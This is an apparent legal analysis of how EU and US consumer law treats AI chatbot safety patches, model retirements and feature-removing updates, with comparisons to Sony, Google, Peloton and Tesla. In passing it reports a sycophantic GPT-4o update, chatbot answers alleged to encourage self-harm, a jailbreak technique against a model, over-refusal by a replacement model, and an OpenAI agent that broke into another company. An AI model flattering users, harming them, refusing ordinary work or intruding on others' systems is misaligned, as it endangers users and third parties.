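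OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* promise more. OpenAI agrees to provide its services with reasonable skill and care, but does not promise to keep them "in their current form for any particular period of time". It may change them for reasons including safety, new technology and the usual course of development. Here the 30 days' notice appears to cover harmful changes to the services as well as to the terms. OpenAI also acknowledges that consumers in the European Economic Area have a legal guarantee and that a contract cannot remove their statutory rights. People who use ChatGPT for business get fewer concessions and are subject to California law and a liability cap like the American one.

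Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) warn that its services "are novel and will change". The company reserves the right to modify, suspend or discontinue them at any time without notice, and accepts no liability for doing so. It doesn't guarantee that any feature will remain available, but it does promise not to change the price of a subscription during the current term. A separate version, presumably for European customers, names Anthropic's Irish company as the other party to the contract.

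Of the three companies, Google comes closest to accepting safety updates as a duty. In its July terms for Denmark, Google (2026) promises to change or stop its services only for valid reasons and states that it "must" make the updates that keep them in conformity with the law. In the May 2024 version, it wrote only that it "sometimes" made these updates. In the 2026 terms, Google also promises to email customers in advance about changes that make a service worse for them, except in urgent situations such as preventing abuse or harm, which could include many safety patches.

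Under Article 22 of the EU's conformity directive, a term that takes away a consumer's protection does not bind her. She would therefore not be bound by an "as is" clause, a ban on refunds that the directive requires, or a blanket exclusion of liability for changes. A company can lower the standard only by telling the customer, when she signs up, which characteristic falls short and getting her express and separate agreement. A warning in the general terms that answers may be wrong doesn't meet this requirement, though it makes expecting perfect accuracy less reasonable. Clauses that let the company change the service are partly valid, because Article 19 allows changes beyond those needed for conformity if the company meets certain conditions.

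American disclaimers are more likely to hold up against a customer who sues for breach of warranty, although OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that some places restrict such disclaimers. They are less useful against an accusation of deceptive advertising under a state's consumer protection law. A customer's agreement to arbitrate disputes also doesn't bind a state that sues in its own name, because the state never agreed to it.

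### Does a safety patch restore what was promised?

When customers object to a safety patch, the company can reply that it is only giving them what it owed them all along. The argument goes like this:

1. The company sold the product as safe.
2. The old behaviour was unsafe.
3. The patch removes that behaviour.
4. Therefore the patch delivers what the company already owed.

A company has a good reason to argue in the EU that a patch only does what is necessary for conformity. If so, Article 19's conditions for other changes do not apply, including the customer's right to leave if the change harms her. But the company would also be admitting that the service did not conform before the patch, and customers may be owed part of the price for that period. American courts generally don't let people use a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective, but a company's public explanation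 of the repair might not get the same protection.

The first premise needs a promise specific enough to break. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, alleging among other things that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT as safe. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) collects many of OpenAI's public statements. On its website, OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission", which describes the company's aims, and a court might treat it as an opinion. By Florida's account, OpenAI also assured parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, which is much closer to a claim of fact. Anthropic's consumer terms describe the company as "an AI safety and research company", but a buyer can learn very little from this about how Fable 5 will behave.

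A promise about one danger doesn't cover all the others. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers is thinking about self-harm or sexual content, not about whether a stranger could use it to attack a computer network. Timing also matters, since an advertisement from 2026 could not have persuaded anybody to subscribe in 2024. The first premise is therefore easiest to defend when the patch addresses the danger the company told its customers not to worry about.

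The second premise depends on the standard of safety and on who was in danger. Florida quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence against the model, but OpenAI was explaining the April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days. One user named in the complaint, 16-year-old Adam Raine, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. By Florida's account, he died on the day of a conference talk held before the update. GPT-4o may well have been dangerous before the update, as Florida alleges, but the admission doesn't establish that.

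The danger of Fable 5 lay mainly in what somebody else might do with it. The programmer was not at risk when it debugged her code in June. Society had good reason to want the Amazon researchers' technique blocked, but it is hard to see how blocking it gave *her* something she had been missing. Anthropic could argue more convincingly that the classifier restored continuity, one of the qualities the directive names. Subscribers had no Fable 5 at all during the suspension, and if it could not return without the classifier, adding the classifier gave them most of their product back.

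The third premise is usually only partly true. Fable 5's new classifier blocks nearly all attempts with the Amazon researchers' technique, but other techniques may still work. A buyer can't reasonably expect Anthropic to stop every conceivable attack. But if the original fault comes back after a repair, EU law lets the consumer get a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract.

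Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Companies sell their models as useful as well as safe. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI has advertised ChatGPT for running a 2,000-acre farm, growing a family tamale business and fixing cars. If OpenAI patched ChatGPT to stop it answering questions about farm chemicals, the company might keep a promise to parents while breaking one to farmers. The argument also needs the premise that the patch took away nothing else the company owed.

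That premise is most plausible for narrow patches. The directive exempts a company from the conditions on modifications only for changes that are *necessary* to maintain conformity. If a narrower filter would have removed the danger just as well, the extra refusals from a broader one were not necessary. The restoration argument works well for OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because nobody had promised subscribers a sycophantic model.

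It works less well for the programmer. Fable 5's patch addressed a danger to other people rather than a fault in what she had bought, and it took away help with an ordinary task. Still, she probably couldn't show that the service as a whole had stopped conforming. She saw a notice and got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, and one blocked request doesn't make a model unfit for coding. If the filter had stopped a third of her requests, her case would be much stronger.

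### When failing to patch is the alleged breach

In 2026 several US states used the first two premises of the restoration argument against OpenAI. They allege that the company sold ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that it broke the law by leaving ChatGPT unsafe.

Kentucky had already sued the company behind another chatbot, Character.AI. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls that suit the first state action of its kind. Florida followed with its suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida accuses them of deception and also alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair practices by "designing, offering, and maintaining" a dangerous product. The word "maintaining" covers what OpenAI did, or failed to do, after people had started using ChatGPT. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection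 law.

For its deception claim, Florida has to show a statement, omission or practice that was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. It does not have to prove that anyone received a warranty or that ChatGPT is a good. Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT could be wrong. OpenAI could point out that its terms contain that warning, so the dispute may depend on whether a reasonable person who saw the advertisements would also have read the terms.

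On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their own consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages some people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests for safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also complain about AI agents that hacked into other companies. This is a broad idea of consumer harm, since the companies attacked may not have been OpenAI's customers.

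*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply. The company says it has built protections for different ages that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It mentions parental controls and break reminders, and says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". On the hacking, Fortune reports that OpenAI is reviewing what it calls misaligned models and has found nothing else comparable to a July incident in which one of its agents broke into another AI company. No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

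OpenAI may already have patched the product at issue in the October suits. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide, and all the incidents in the suits may have happened before then. The states answer that it is far from clear that the new version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses products for children, said in October that some of the protections did not work as intended.

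Even a perfect patch in August would not make an assurance from May true. It could end a continuing breach and reduce later harm, but it could not undo people's earlier reliance on the assurance. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) lists among Florida's demands an order to stop OpenAI misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. OpenAI could comply with such an order by making ChatGPT safer or by no longer advertising it as safe. If it stopped advertising safety, it could no longer tell people who subscribed afterwards that a new refusal merely delivered what it had advertised to them. Changing the advertising would not remove Florida's other claims, which include negligence and strict liability according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

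According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states have asked the courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates and strengthen its protections, and to impose penalties and damages. Such cases can succeed without a final judgment, as when Meta agreed in August 2026 to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

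If the courts grant the states' request, OpenAI will have to patch a product that millions of adults use, many of them without complaint. A court order would give the company an excellent reason for the change, but an adult subscriber who lost something useful would still have a different service from the one she paid for. The rules for changing a service during a subscription would determine whether she could leave without losing money.

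## When an update changes the service in consumer law

An EU subscriber who loses something useful in an update can sometimes leave early and get part of her money back. That right comes from Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which covers services supplied over a period of time, including chatbot subscriptions. The directive creates a common regime through maximum harmonisation (*Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader*, 2022), so national parliaments can't make these rules stricter or weaker unless the directive allows it. A German subscriber therefore has nearly the same rights as a Portuguese one. The United States has no general equivalent, so American subscribers mostly depend on the company's terms.

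### From an update to a right to leave

A company that wants to change a service during a subscription has to answer these questions:

1. Is the change necessary to keep the service in conformity? If so, Article 19 does not restrict it. Anything beyond that is a modification, and the remaining questions apply.
2. Does the contract allow the modification and give a valid reason for it?
3. Is the modification free of extra cost for the customer?
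4. Has the company told customers about it clearly and comprehensibly?
5. Does it harm customers' access to the service or their use of it, and is the harm more than minor? If not, the company has done enough.
6. If the harm is more than minor, can customers keep the unmodified version at no extra cost, and does that version still conform? If so, they have no special right to leave, but the company must tell them about this option in advance.
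7. If they can't keep it, the company must tell them reasonably in advance what will change, when, and that they may leave. It must do so on a "durable medium", a form they can keep, such as an email. They then have 30 days to end the contract free of charge, counted from the day they receive this information or the day of the change, whichever is later.

A clause that lets a company change anything at any time without giving a reason fails on the second question. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention adapting a service to new technology or to a growing number of users as valid reasons. They don't mention safety, but their list is open-ended. OpenAI's European terms list safety reasons, which a court could check against the facts. They also list the usual course of development, which would cover almost anything the company does and so hardly counts as a reason.

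The fourth question applies even to improvements. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to inform European subscribers of every modification, however small.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for "minor", but its recitals call for an objective judgement based on the purpose of the service and what is normal for services of that type. A new refusal might therefore ruin one subscriber's project and still count as minor if most of the chatbot's users would hardly notice it. But Article 19 refers to "the consumer's access to or use of" the service, which gives the subscriber some room to argue from her own use.

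Companies will rarely be able to offer the old version of a model after a safety patch. A filter against cyberattacks, for example, won't stop attackers if they can avoid it by using the old version. Keeping the old version available is more practical when an update changes a model's personality. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers who missed it after the release of GPT-5.

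Article 19 has no exception for emergencies. If people are already using a model to attack computer networks, its developer can't wait a month before installing a filter. A court might then accept a few hours' notice as "reasonably in advance". The developer could also argue that the patch was a security update it already owed its customers, in which case Article 19 would not require advance notice.

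For a monthly subscriber, the right to leave under Article 19 is worth only a few euros. OpenAI's European terms already let customers cancel at any time, but after the first 14 days the company normally doesn't refund the rest of the month. A customer who leaves under Article 19 gets back what she paid for the time after she leaves. Someone who has paid for a year in advance could get back much more.

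Business customers must rely on their contracts for similar protection. In its 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises to email them if an update materially reduces the functionality of its services. They then have five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' written notice. This right to leave does not cover changes to features provided as a beta or for evaluation.

### One patch under two sets of facts

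Suppose a company sells a chatbot for €20 a month to people who look after relatives at home. Marta, a subscriber in Spain, uses it to check the doses of her father's medicines. Two of them are imported, and the chatbot's database has no official leaflet for either. On June 1 the company installs a patch that stops the chatbot from giving a dose for any medicine without a leaflet in the database.

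Suppose first that the company promised on its order page that the chatbot would give doses only from official leaflets. In April an update broke the check for a leaflet, and the chatbot started guessing. Some of its guesses were dangerously wrong, although those about the two imported medicines happened to be right. The patch is then upkeep that the company owed Marta from the day the check failed, and no contract clause is needed to justify it. The company must tell her about the update, but losing the guesses doesn't entitle her to end the contract under Article 19. If she has a claim, it concerns the weeks before the patch, when the service did not match its description.

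Now suppose that the order page described a general assistant for carers and didn't mention leaflets or doses. The chatbot answered questions about imported medicines from medical reference books, and it made no more mistakes than its competitors. In May the company's insurer asked it to stop offering these answers, and it installed the same patch. Nothing was wrong with the service before, so the patch is a modification.

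The company now needs a contract that allows changes for a reason such as reducing legal or safety risks. It can't charge for the patch. Since carers often ask about doses, the harm is probably more than minor, so the company has to warn subscribers in advance. If it emails Marta on May 15, she can leave until July 1. If the email arrives only on June 20, the company has broken the rule on advance notice, and she has until July 20 to leave.

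If she leaves on June 11, ten days into the 30-day month she paid for on June 1, her refund is €20 × 20/30, or about €13.33. She would have no right to leave if the company let carers keep the old answers for free and the service still conformed, but she would have that right if the company charged €3 a month for them.

Marta sees the same refusal in both cases, and the engineer who wrote the patch might not know which case applied. The result depends on what the company had promised and whether the old service was faulty. This gives companies a reason to describe their products narrowly, because listing more limits on the order page lets them present more of the later refusals as upkeep.

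### Was Prime Video sold without advertising?

In practice, order pages often don't mention the feature that a customer later loses, and German courts have disagreed about what the omission means. On January 3, 2024, Amazon emailed its German Prime subscribers that films and series on Prime Video would contain limited advertising from February 5. The email said that the price would stay at €8.99 a month and that customers did not need to do anything. They could pay another €2.99 to avoid the advertisements. Prime Video had previously shown some advertising, such as at half-time in football matches, but had never interrupted its films and series with it.

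Germany's federation of consumer centres sued Amazon over the email. On December 16, 2025, Munich Regional Court I ruled that the email was misleading (LG München I, *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung*, case 33 O 3266/24). Amazon had implied that it could make the change alone, but in the court's view it needed its customers' consent.

The Munich judges accepted that Amazon's terms did not specify how much advertising its films would contain or where, but they inferred a promise of ad-free films from other evidence. Amazon had repeatedly called the new advertising a "change" and had begun charging extra for ad-free viewing, which had been standard. The extra cost almost a third of the subscription price, so by Amazon's own pricing the change was very large. The judges also thought that people who pay to watch a film expect to see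 it without interruptions. Amazon's terms seemed to confirm this, since they mentioned advertising only in connection with free content. The court ordered Amazon to send customers a correction once the judgment became final.

A consumer centre brought a separate case seeking money for subscribers, and 180,306 people had joined it by January 2026. For those who had not paid the extra €2.99, the centre demanded at least half of their fees since February 2024. The Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG) dismissed the case, 102 VKl 1/24 e, on July 17, 2026. Its judgment, *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026), rejects almost every point of the Munich court's reasoning.

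The Bavarian judges held that a contract's content depends on its terms, and that an email sent years later can't add to them. By "change", Amazon could have meant one that the contract already allowed. German media law treats advertising as a normal part of a service like Prime Video, so the judges looked for a clear sign that Amazon had given up the right to show it, and found none. The same Prime subscription includes a music service that Amazon expressly describes as free of advertising, which suggested that its silence about video was not an oversight.

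The consumer centre also relied on years of uninterrupted films and on old advertisements. The judges replied that if past practice alone created a duty, a company would have to continue whatever it had once done. One advertisement was an American press release from 2011 about a service that did not yet exist in Germany, and another, from 2016, concerned films that customers bought or rented separately. Subscribers who didn't pay extra had also lost the best picture and sound quality and Watch Party, a feature for watching together from different places. But Amazon's terms expressly did not guarantee picture quality, and they didn't mention Watch Party.

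The Bavarian court has the better argument about the email. If a company's notice of a change could prove that it had promised the old service, companies would take a legal risk by sending honest notices. The court's treatment of reasonable expectations is less convincing. It decided what was normal for a streaming service by comparing Prime Video with its competitors after February 2024, and the consumer centre had conceded that advertising was common among them. This method lowers the standard whenever a whole industry gets worse at once. If every company's chatbot began refusing medical questions in the same year, no subscriber could complain that the refusals were abnormal.

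Neither court decided whether the advertising met the conditions of Article 19. The Munich court held that the German version, section 327r of the Civil Code, didn't apply because Amazon was not supplying Prime Video permanently. That reasoning is doubtful, since the directive's recitals count even streaming a single video clip as continuous supply. The Bavarian court found no defect and dismissed the claim without applying section 327r. But a service can change for the worse without being defective, and Article 19 addresses that situation.

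The Munich judgment was not yet final when the Bavarian court criticised it. The Bavarian judgment was also open to appeal when delivered, so Germany's Federal Court of Justice may have to resolve the conflict.

If the Bavarian approach prevails, chatbot subscribers will find it hard to claim that a company promised them a particular behaviour. A chatbot's warmth or its willingness to discuss medicines is more like Watch Party than the advertising-free music, because the company provided it, perhaps for years, without mentioning it in the contract. The court's approach to measuring loss would help subscribers, though. It concluded that if Prime Video had been defective, the loss would depend on what every subscriber could have used, regardless of how much each of them watched. By the same logic, someone claiming compensation for a defective chatbot would not have to prove that she had asked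 the questions it now refuses to answer.

### The #keep4o complaint

#keep4o is a campaign by users who want OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which the company retired from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In March the campaign published its *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) for Plus and Pro subscribers in the EU, Iceland and Norway. It advises them to complain to OpenAI first and then to their national European Consumer Centre, a free service that helps with cross-border disputes. Subscribers can use the guide's model letter, which cites the directive, to ask OpenAI to restore GPT-4o or refund part of the subscription.

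The campaign argues that OpenAI gave only 15 days' notice of a harmful change. It says Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised "plenty of advance notice" in August 2025 and said in October that there was no plan to retire the model. It also cites a test in which the replacement refused harmless requests more often.

To use Article 19, subscribers first have to show that the retirement was a modification, which is the easiest part. OpenAI (2026) said that retiring old models lets it focus on the ones most people use. It did not suggest that it had to remove GPT-4o for ChatGPT to conform. Keeping GPT-4o available in the API doesn't satisfy the exception for keeping the old version, because developers pay for the API separately.

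Proving more than minor harm is harder. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which shows how few people the change affected but not how badly. OpenAI had acknowledged that some subscribers preferred the model's warmth and needed more time to move their creative work to another model. But it had also given newer models adjustable warmth and a choice of styles such as "Friendly". A court would probably call the loss minor if it considered the average ChatGPT subscriber, but might not if it considered someone who had chosen GPT-4o every day for a year.

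The campaign has better arguments about notice than the ones it uses. Altman's remark in October described the company's plans at the time, and plans can change. His promise of plenty of notice was vague, but OpenAI's European terms specify 30 days. If that clause already applied in January 2026, subscribers got half the notice their contract promised. OpenAI's announcement also didn't mention a right to leave. It was a web page that the company could edit, so it probably wasn't a durable medium, and a subscriber should check whether she also received an email. The campaign's summary of Article 19 leaves out both the durable medium requirement and the duty to tell customers about their right to leave.

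The remedy is the weakest part of the campaign's case. Article 19 lets customers end the contract, but a subscriber who sends the campaign's template letter asks for the old model or a refund and doesn't give notice to cancel. The campaign also doesn't mention the 30-day limit for ending the contract, which would have expired on March 15 for someone who had received proper notice. It recommends waiting two or three weeks for OpenAI's reply, so a subscriber who followed this advice in early March could have missed the deadline. She might still argue that the 30 days had never started, because OpenAI had not sent her the required information.

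To get GPT-4o back, a subscriber would have to show that ChatGPT did not conform without it. The directive doesn't specify what happens if a company modifies a service without meeting the conditions, so she could argue that the company still owes her the earlier service. But she would first have to establish that the earlier service included a right to GPT-4o, and the Bavarian court would require more evidence than the fact that ChatGPT used to offer it. The Munich court's approach would help her more, though OpenAI never put a separate price on GPT-4o as Amazon did on films without interruptions.

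OpenAI gave its organisational customers seven weeks longer with GPT-4o than it gave consumers, even though the directive protects consumers and not businesses. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, until April 3.

No authority appears to have ruled on the campaign's argument. The campaign recommends complaining to European Consumer Centres, but this is unlikely to produce a ruling because the centres offer only voluntary mediation. A complaint does create a formal record, as the campaign points out, but only a court or a consumer regulator could decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

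### Patches made under legal pressure

OpenAI retired GPT-4o by choice, but a company may also change a service because a court or regulator demands it. In March 2026 the EU's highest court considered who should bear the consequences when this happened to Magyar Telekom, a Hungarian telecoms company.

Magyar Telekom offered contracts with a "zero tariff", under which data used in certain apps did not count towards customers' monthly allowance. The EU court ruled in 2020 and 2021 that such clauses broke the EU's rules on open internet access, and the Hungarian regulator then ordered companies to change their contracts. Under EU telecoms law, customers can normally leave free of charge when a provider changes a contract. One exception covers changes that EU or national law directly imposes, and Magyar Telekom argued that this exception applied.

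The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed on March 12, in case C-514/24. Its press release, *A subscriber may terminate a contract for internet access, without costs* (2026), explains that the exception applies only when new or amended legislation directly requires the change. A court judgment doesn't meet that test because it clarifies what existing law has meant since it came into force. The European telecoms regulators' guidelines are not binding, and the Hungarian regulator had only applied an existing rule to a particular case.

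*CJEU Reiterates The Strength Of Consumers' Termination Rights* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, concludes that customers can leave even when a provider acts under pressure from a regulator. *ECJ Strengthens Consumer Rights*, from the German technology news site heise online, concludes more broadly that companies must not pass the risk of an unlawful tariff on to their customers.

The ruling doesn't bind courts in disputes about chatbots, because it interprets a telecoms directive. But AI companies are in an even weaker position than Magyar Telekom was, because Article 19 has no exception for changes that the law requires. Legal pressure may give a company a valid reason for a modification, but customers can still end the contract if the modification does more than minor harm.

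An AI company would do better to argue that the patch was not a modification. Customers can reasonably expect a lawful service, so a patch that makes an unlawful service lawful may only restore conformity. Similarly, the directive's recitals state that a breach of data protection law can amount to a lack of conformity, depending on the circumstances.

The reasoning in Magyar Telekom, which let telecoms customers leave their contracts, could then keep chatbot customers in theirs. If a judgment shows that the law had required a protection all along, the chatbot was faulty from the day the company sold it, and the patch is upkeep.

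Anthropic could not easily make this argument about the classifier that Fable 5 had when it returned after the US export controls. Those controls are not EU or member state law, and they don't show that Fable 5 had failed to conform in Europe. So if the programmer is a hobbyist in the EU, the classifier looks like a modification. Whether she could end her contract depends on how often the classifier interrupts her, since one blocked request is probably minor.

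If the eight American states suing OpenAI obtain changes to ChatGPT, the company could install the resulting patch worldwide. A subscriber in Vienna who lost something important could then cancel under Article 19 and get a refund, while one in Phoenix would have to rely on OpenAI's terms, even though Arizona had asked for the patch.

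## Cars, consoles and treadmills changed by software updates

American subscribers have no equivalent of Article 19, but American courts and regulators have dealt with similar losses in products that people own. Manufacturers can now change a games console, a phone, a treadmill or a car over the internet years after selling it. Several have done this to remove something, citing safety or security. Some of their customers got their money back, and others got nothing.

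Few of these disputes ended in a ruling. In a settlement, the two sides agree on terms, which a judge may check for fairness, but nobody decides who was right about the law. A recall doesn't decide that either. It requires a company to deal with a hazard, but can leave open what the company owes people for a function it took away.

### The console that stopped running Linux

Sony introduced the PlayStation 3 in 2006. Early models had a feature called "Other OS", which let owners install Linux, a free operating system, and use the console as an ordinary computer. Courthouse News reported that Anthony Ventura, who later led a lawsuit against Sony, said he had chosen the PS3 over cheaper rivals because of this feature. In 2009 Sony left the feature out of a new model, but assured owners of older consoles that they would keep it.

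On March 28, 2010, Sony announced that an update on April 1 would disable the feature "due to security concerns". The PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) told owners that they could decline the update, but would then lose access to Sony's online network, to any new game or film disc that required the update, and to copyright-protected videos stored on a media server. If they accepted, they would lose any data saved under the other operating system unless they backed it up first.

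Owners sued, alleging that Sony's real purpose was to save money. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed their case in *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2011). The owners had said Sony's conduct was like Toyota disabling the batteries of hybrid cars it had already sold. Judge Richard Seeborg thought it was more like Toyota running a private driving park for its customers and later admitting hybrids only if their owners let it disable the batteries. An owner who refused would lose the park but still have a working hybrid.

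Seeborg noted that Sony had never promised to keep its online network running for any particular period. If Sony could close the network altogether, he reasoned, it could also set conditions for using it. Owners who cared more about Linux could keep it by staying offline, so in his view Sony had removed the feature only from people who agreed.

The weak step in the argument is the move from being able to close the network to being able to set conditions on its use. Closing the network would have lost Sony a great deal of business, while shutting out a few Linux users lost it very little, so owners had reason to fear only the second. By Sony's own account, owners who refused the update would also lose some video playback and be unable to play future discs, and neither of those is obviously part of an online service.

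The Ninth Circuit appeals court partly reversed the dismissal in January 2014. Tushnet (2014), in *Ninth Circuit revives consumer claims against Sony*, explains that the warranty claims still failed because the update came after Sony's one-year express warranty had ended, and the terms of service warned that updates might cause "some loss of functionality". But the court let the owners argue that Sony's statements at the time of sale had misled them. They had paid extra for a console that could run Linux and play online, and after the update it could do only one. Most of these claims did not require the owners to show that Sony had planned the change when it sold the consoles, so a company can be liable for a description it sincerely believed.

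The court also revived a claim that Sony had acted unfairly. Under the test it applied, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably have avoided, and if no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs that harm. The owners had alleged all of this. They said they could not reasonably have avoided the harm because they would have lost access to the network if they had refused the update.

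At this stage of a case, judges assume the complaint is true, so the Ninth Circuit did not find that Sony had misled anyone. Its decision also has little authority as precedent because the court chose not to publish it (Midpage, *Ventura v. Sony Computer Entertainment America, Inc*).

The two sides then agreed to a settlement in 2016. Sony would have paid $55 to people who had used Linux on the console and $9 to some others, according to Truth in Advertising, but the district court refused to approve it. In 2018, the same court approved a $3.75 million fund that would pay each successful claimant up to $65 (*In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation*). The lawyers' share was $1.25 million. Even before administrative costs, the rest could have paid the full $65 to fewer than 39,000 people. Owners had paid between $400 and $600 for the console and waited more than eight years for the settlement.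 Sony admitted no wrongdoing.

At least one European owner seems to have got more, and sooner. Readers who commented under Sony's announcement reported that Amazon had refunded £84, about a fifth of the price, to an owner who cited an EU directive requiring goods to match the seller's description. Amazon had sold the console but played no part in the update. No court ruled on his argument, so the refund shows only what one retailer was willing to pay.

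### The phone with half a battery

In January 2025 Google sent an update to every Pixel 4a, a phone from 2020 that it no longer sold. Unlike the PS3 update, which owners could refuse, this one downloaded automatically, and the phones restarted to apply it. Google said in its *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* (2025) that the update was meant to improve the "stability" of the battery's performance, but acknowledged that some phones would run for less time between charges.

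"Shorter" understated the effect on battery life. According to Android Authority's *Pixel 4a is being recalled* (2025), Google cut the maximum voltage of batteries from one supplier from 4.45 to 3.95 volts, which reduced their charging capacity by 56%. Notebookcheck puts the loss at about half, from 3,080 to 1,539 milliampere-hours. Some owners found that their phones ran down within minutes. According to 9to5Google's *Google removes old Pixel 4a updates after battery patch* (2025), Google took earlier versions of the software off its website two weeks after the update began, so owners could no longer download them there.

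The public learned the real reason in March from the Australian consumer regulator's website. The recall notice from the ACCC (2025) warned that the battery could overheat and cause a fire or burns, and said the update reduced this risk. It added that Australians might be entitled to a refund or replacement under the country's consumer guarantees.

Google had already offered owners of affected phones a choice of a free battery, $50 in cash or $100 towards another Pixel, according to 9to5Google, and they had a year to decide. But they had to choose without knowing the most important fact, that the battery could catch fire. Someone who thought the problem was "stability" might well have taken the $50 and kept the old battery. An owner who had heard only that the update ruined phones might have kept hers offline to avoid it and gone on charging the battery. Google's vagueness therefore made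 the patch less effective as a safety measure.

Six months later Google found a similar fault in another phone and was much more open about it. Google's *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025), dated July 2, stated that batteries might overheat and endanger users, and that a mandatory update would begin on July 8. The update's limits applied only after a battery had been through 400 charge cycles, and affected phones warned their owners at 375. Replacing the battery removed the limits, and Google offered eligible owners a free replacement. Pixel 6a owners had no more choice about the update than Pixel 4a owners, but they knew the reason for it in advance, and many could fully reverse its effects.

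### A safety lock with a monthly fee

Peloton, an American maker of exercise machines, sold its Tread+ treadmill for $4,300 and charged a separate monthly fee for classes. Owners who didn't want the classes could use a mode called "Just Run". In May 2021 Peloton recalled the treadmill after the death of a child and 70 other reported incidents. It agreed with the CPSC, the US regulator for consumer products, to stop selling the machine and give a full refund to anyone who returned it. Owners who kept theirs could have Peloton move it for free to a room that children and pets could not enter. The CPSC also announced that Peloton would add software to lock the treadmill after each use.

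The lock arrived in an automatic update. It required a four-digit code and came on again after 45 seconds without activity, according to SGI Europe's *Peloton pushes software lock to Tread+*. At first, it worked only for people with a membership. The Verge's *Peloton forced its subscription plan on Tread+ owners* reported that anyone without one could no longer use Just Run, and that a membership cost $40 a month. That came to $480 a year, or 11% of the treadmill's price, for someone who only wanted to run.

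Peloton had waived three months of fees for Tread+ owners when it announced the recall, but it applied the waiver to existing subscriptions, so owners who had never subscribed presumably gained nothing. The fan site Pelo Buddy described the lockout as an unintended side effect. Peloton told at least one customer that it was working on a solution and later released an update that let the lock work without a subscription, according to Pelo Buddy's *Peloton support page indicates Tread Lock is now for both*.

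The lock is easy to defend because it keeps small children from starting the belt, but the membership requirement is harder to justify, since Peloton's later update proved that a code could work without a membership. The requirement is therefore what Floridi and his co-authors call a misfunction. Peloton may never have meant to profit from it, but an update can combine a part that safety requires with one that happens to bring in money, and customers have good reason to ask about each part separately.

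The lock was also only a stopgap. In May 2023 Peloton announced a free repair that adds a guard to the back of the treadmill. The guard slows the belt when it touches a person or an object. By then 351 incidents had been reported, with 90 injuries. Peloton also extended the full-refund period to November 6, 2023.

### Tesla's rolling stop

On October 20, 2020, Tesla sent an update to a limited group of drivers who were testing an early version of its "Full Self-Driving" software. It included a function that let the car roll through a junction where every road has a stop sign, without stopping. The function worked as Tesla intended. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car would do this only if the driver had switched the function on, the car was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour, and no road into the junction had a speed limit above 30 miles per hour.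 The car also had to have a clear enough view and detect no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

Tesla met the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and on January 20 it decided to recall all 53,822 affected cars. It knew of no crash or injury that the function had caused. Tesla reported that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, because every car was doing what Tesla had designed it to do. That share would be surprising for a defect such as a cracked component.

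Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about two miles per hour and continued if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). But Tesla told owners in its recall letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had found a safety defect in their cars.

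A stop sign applies to everyone on the road, and a carmaker can't change what it requires by building a car that ignores it. Tesla's software therefore needed repair even though it did what Tesla intended. Musk would have been right only if the maker's intention set the specification. The people most at risk from a rolling stop, such as a cyclist crossing the junction, were also not Tesla's customers and had never agreed to the driver's settings.

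Owners got no money for losing the function. Tesla disabled it in a release planned for early February and in every later release, so a driver could presumably keep it only by never updating the car again. The company planned to mail the letters on March 28, weeks after the change. Tesla had never installed the function at the factory, so drivers received it through one update and lost it through another about fifteen months later. Some of them may have paid for the driving software partly because of it, but it would be hard to argue that Tesla owed them a function that let the car pass stop signs without fully stopping.

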